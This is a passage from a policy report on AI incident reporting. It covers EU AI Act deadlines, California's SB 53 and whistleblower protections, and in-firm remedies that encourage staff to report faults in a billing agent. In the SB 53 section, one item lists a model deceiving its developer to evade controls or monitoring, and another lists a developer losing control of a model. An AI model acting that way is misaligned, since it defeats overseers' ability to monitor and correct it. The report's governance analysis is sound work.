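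*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that a serious incident is one that involves death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other cases. They don't have to report near misses.

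These deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident. If the employee who notices it keeps quiet, the company may not know it has anything to report. The law therefore depends partly on employees' willingness to speak up, which a usage target might reduce.

Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main deadline for the eight listed areas is now 2 December 2027 and the deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act should take full effect. Articles 72 and 73 also concern high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect before those dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen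 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives the EU more time and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

Even in 2028, these articles would not cover the wholesaler's billing agent, because preparing invoices is not on the high-risk list. That could change if the wholesaler started using the agent for something else, such as ranking job applicants. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use also takes on the provider's obligations.

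The Act does extend the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. This could protect an employee who reveals that a company is ignoring its duty to monitor a recruitment tool. But a clerk who tells the IT desk about a swapped digit is reporting a fault, not a breach of the Act, so the Act doesn't protect the clerk if the manager retaliates.

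### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
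- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it includes dangerous deception that has not yet harmed anyone. New York has adopted the same definition in its law on frontier models.

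SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the company's response. Like ASRS, this protects the person's identity and lets them see that somebody has acted.

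The law doesn't cover the billing clerk, because the wholesaler doesn't develop frontier models. The definition would also exclude many employees of a frontier developer, such as an accountant who noticed odd behaviour while using the company's model. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but a wrong invoice doesn't qualify. Other whistleblower laws might protect a clerk who revealed that the wholesaler was knowingly overcharging customers, but they probably wouldn't protect one who only thought the agent was unreliable.

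*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of academics advising the governor, came out three months before California passed SB 53. It recommended whistleblower protection and a system of "adverse event reporting" to monitor the effects of AI after release. Depending on its threshold, such a system could include much smaller harms than the catastrophes in SB 53.

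### Proposals for collecting smaller failures

Industries with mature safety systems routinely record near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and little research on how to support people who report AI incidents voluntarily. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard report template. They argue that automatic monitoring is not enough, citing a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

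Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, a public collection with a leaderboard to encourage submissions. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used a language model to classify 1,256 of its incidents and found that 286 had happened at work. But the database's entries are based mostly on news stories, and journalists are unlikely to write about an invoice that a clerk corrected in ten seconds. The database will therefore contain few of the failures that a usage target would be most likely to hide.

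Aggregated individual reporting, which Dai and colleagues propose, is better suited to small failures. An organisation collects reports about one AI system from the people it affects, looks for patterns as the reports accumulate, and acts on those it finds. The organisation could be the provider, a deployer or an outsider such as a charity. A hospital might learn from doctors' comments that its note-taking software often gets scheduled medicines wrong, then warn its doctors and tell the provider. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

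Such a scheme can find a fault even when people report only a small share of cases. Suppose clerks file 15 reports about wrong amounts, 12 of them on invoices over €4,000, which make up a fifth of all invoices. Large invoices have produced 16 times as many reports per invoice as small ones, so engineers know where to look. If a usage target halved the reporting rate for both kinds of invoice, the expected ratio would stay the same, but collecting 15 reports would take twice as long. The ratio would mislead engineers if clerks were just more likely to report mistakes involving large sums.

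Collecting detailed records of failures could also make people less willing to describe them. Li and Zhao give the example of photocopier technicians, who used to teach one another by telling stories about difficult repairs. An employer that wants an AI system to learn from such stories might turn them into permanent records with names and dates. Employees who fear that a manager will use the records against them may leave out the most useful details or stay silent. Li and Zhao offer no data on how often this happens, but the six months in which the FAA received no reports suggest the concern is realistic.

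They ask whether companies should keep records for learning separate from those for appraisals, and whether a record needs a name at all. ASRS resolves both questions by keeping the account of the event and destroying the link to the person. An employer cannot always do the same, because it might need to know which clerk approved a wrong invoice to refund the right customer or spot fraud.

### Remedies inside a firm

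Employers can protect people who report AI faults without waiting for new laws. Five remedies seem promising, though most of the evidence for them comes from settings other than offices that use AI.

| Remedy | How it should help | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep usage counts out of appraisals | Less harm to the person's standing (t) | Announced at Amazon and Meta |
| Count a justified refusal to use the tool as use | Less lost progress towards the target (c), and less harm to standing (t) | Proposed; Amazon's memo comes closest |
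| Send reports to someone who does not own the target | Less harm to standing (t) | Tried in aviation |
| Publish fixes | A better perceived chance of a fix (p) | Tried in aviation |
| Sample logs independently | Finds failures that nobody reports | Tried at airlines and AI developers |

One remedy may not be enough. In the clerk's example, the target made a fix less likely, slowed reporting and increased the harm to the clerk's standing. The clerk would still stay silent if the employer reversed only one of these changes. An employer that removed AI usage from appraisals and saw no increase in reports might wrongly conclude that fear had never been a problem.

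Amazon promised not to evaluate staff by their token statistics, but the promise did little for employees who still expected to be evaluated that way. The FAA had a similar problem, which NASA solved by withholding the names of people who filed reports from the regulator. An employer could likewise show managers only team totals, so that staff would not have to trust anyone to ignore individual figures. Meta has gone further than Amazon by dropping AI use from its review criteria, but the press accounts don't cover whether employees reported more faults afterwards.

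Under a rule that credits justified refusals, a clerk who prepares an invoice by hand and explains why the agent got it wrong would receive the same credit as one who used the agent. The explanation would also serve as an error report. Halving a quota, as the medical-device company did, gives people more time but no credit for work they do without the tool.

None of the employers described earlier is known to give full credit for a refusal. Even at Amazon, an engineer who documents why a tool doesn't help lowers the team's adoption figure by not using it. Some clerks who dislike AI might abuse the rule by writing an excuse for every invoice. A manager could check by running the agent on a few of those invoices, which would also help engineers reproduce any real faults.

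**An independent recipient.** In the 1990s airlines began to run internal reporting schemes under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA. The FAA gives pilots limited immunity for what they report. These schemes can find problems specific to one company and help it fix them cheaply. But NASA warns that fear of legal liability can distort an airline's investigations, that pilots may not be fully open about their mistakes, and that a company may suppress embarrassing information. Most of these schemes therefore share their data with ASRS.

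In the billing office, reports could go to the internal auditor instead of the manager responsible for raising AI use. The auditor would remove names from the reports and tell the provider about the faults. But an auditor may not have the power to change or withdraw the agent, and clerks who saw nothing happen would lower their estimate of p. The employer could prevent this by requiring whoever runs the agent to answer each report by a fixed date.

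**Published fixes.** NASA has sent pilots a monthly newsletter of lessons from their reports since 1979, and it is now read more than 1.5 million times a year. NASA, which runs the reporting system, believes that this feedback encourages people to keep reporting. That belief doesn't come from an experiment, but it is consistent with the clerk's decision. If nothing else about the target changed, the clerk would report once they thought the chance of a fix was above about 43 per cent. A notice that the provider had corrected the swapped digits after two clerks complained could plausibly raise their estimate that far. It would also show colleagues that complaining had been acceptable. An employer with few fixes to announce would gain little from a newsletter.

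Someone outside the billing team could compare a random sample of invoices with the original orders. This would reveal errors that clerks missed as well as those they chose not to report. Suppose the auditor checks 400 invoices in the month after the target and finds that the agent got 20 amounts wrong, including those that clerks later corrected. The agent's failure rate is then about 5 per cent, with a plausible range of 3 to 7. At two minutes per invoice, the check takes about 13 hours.

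In the earlier example, the agent did 21,000 real jobs that month, so the sample implies about 1,050 failures. Clerks reported 53 of them, or 5 per cent. If a similar check before the target had shown that they reported 12 per cent, the office would have good reason to think it was hearing about a smaller share of failures. The auditor could then plant a few errors to find out whether clerks were overlooking them or choosing not to report them.

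Random checks have the same weakness as flight recorders. If a customer changes an order by phone, the invoice may match the written order and still be wrong. To find the error, the auditor would have to ask the clerk who took the call, and the clerk would need to feel safe answering honestly.
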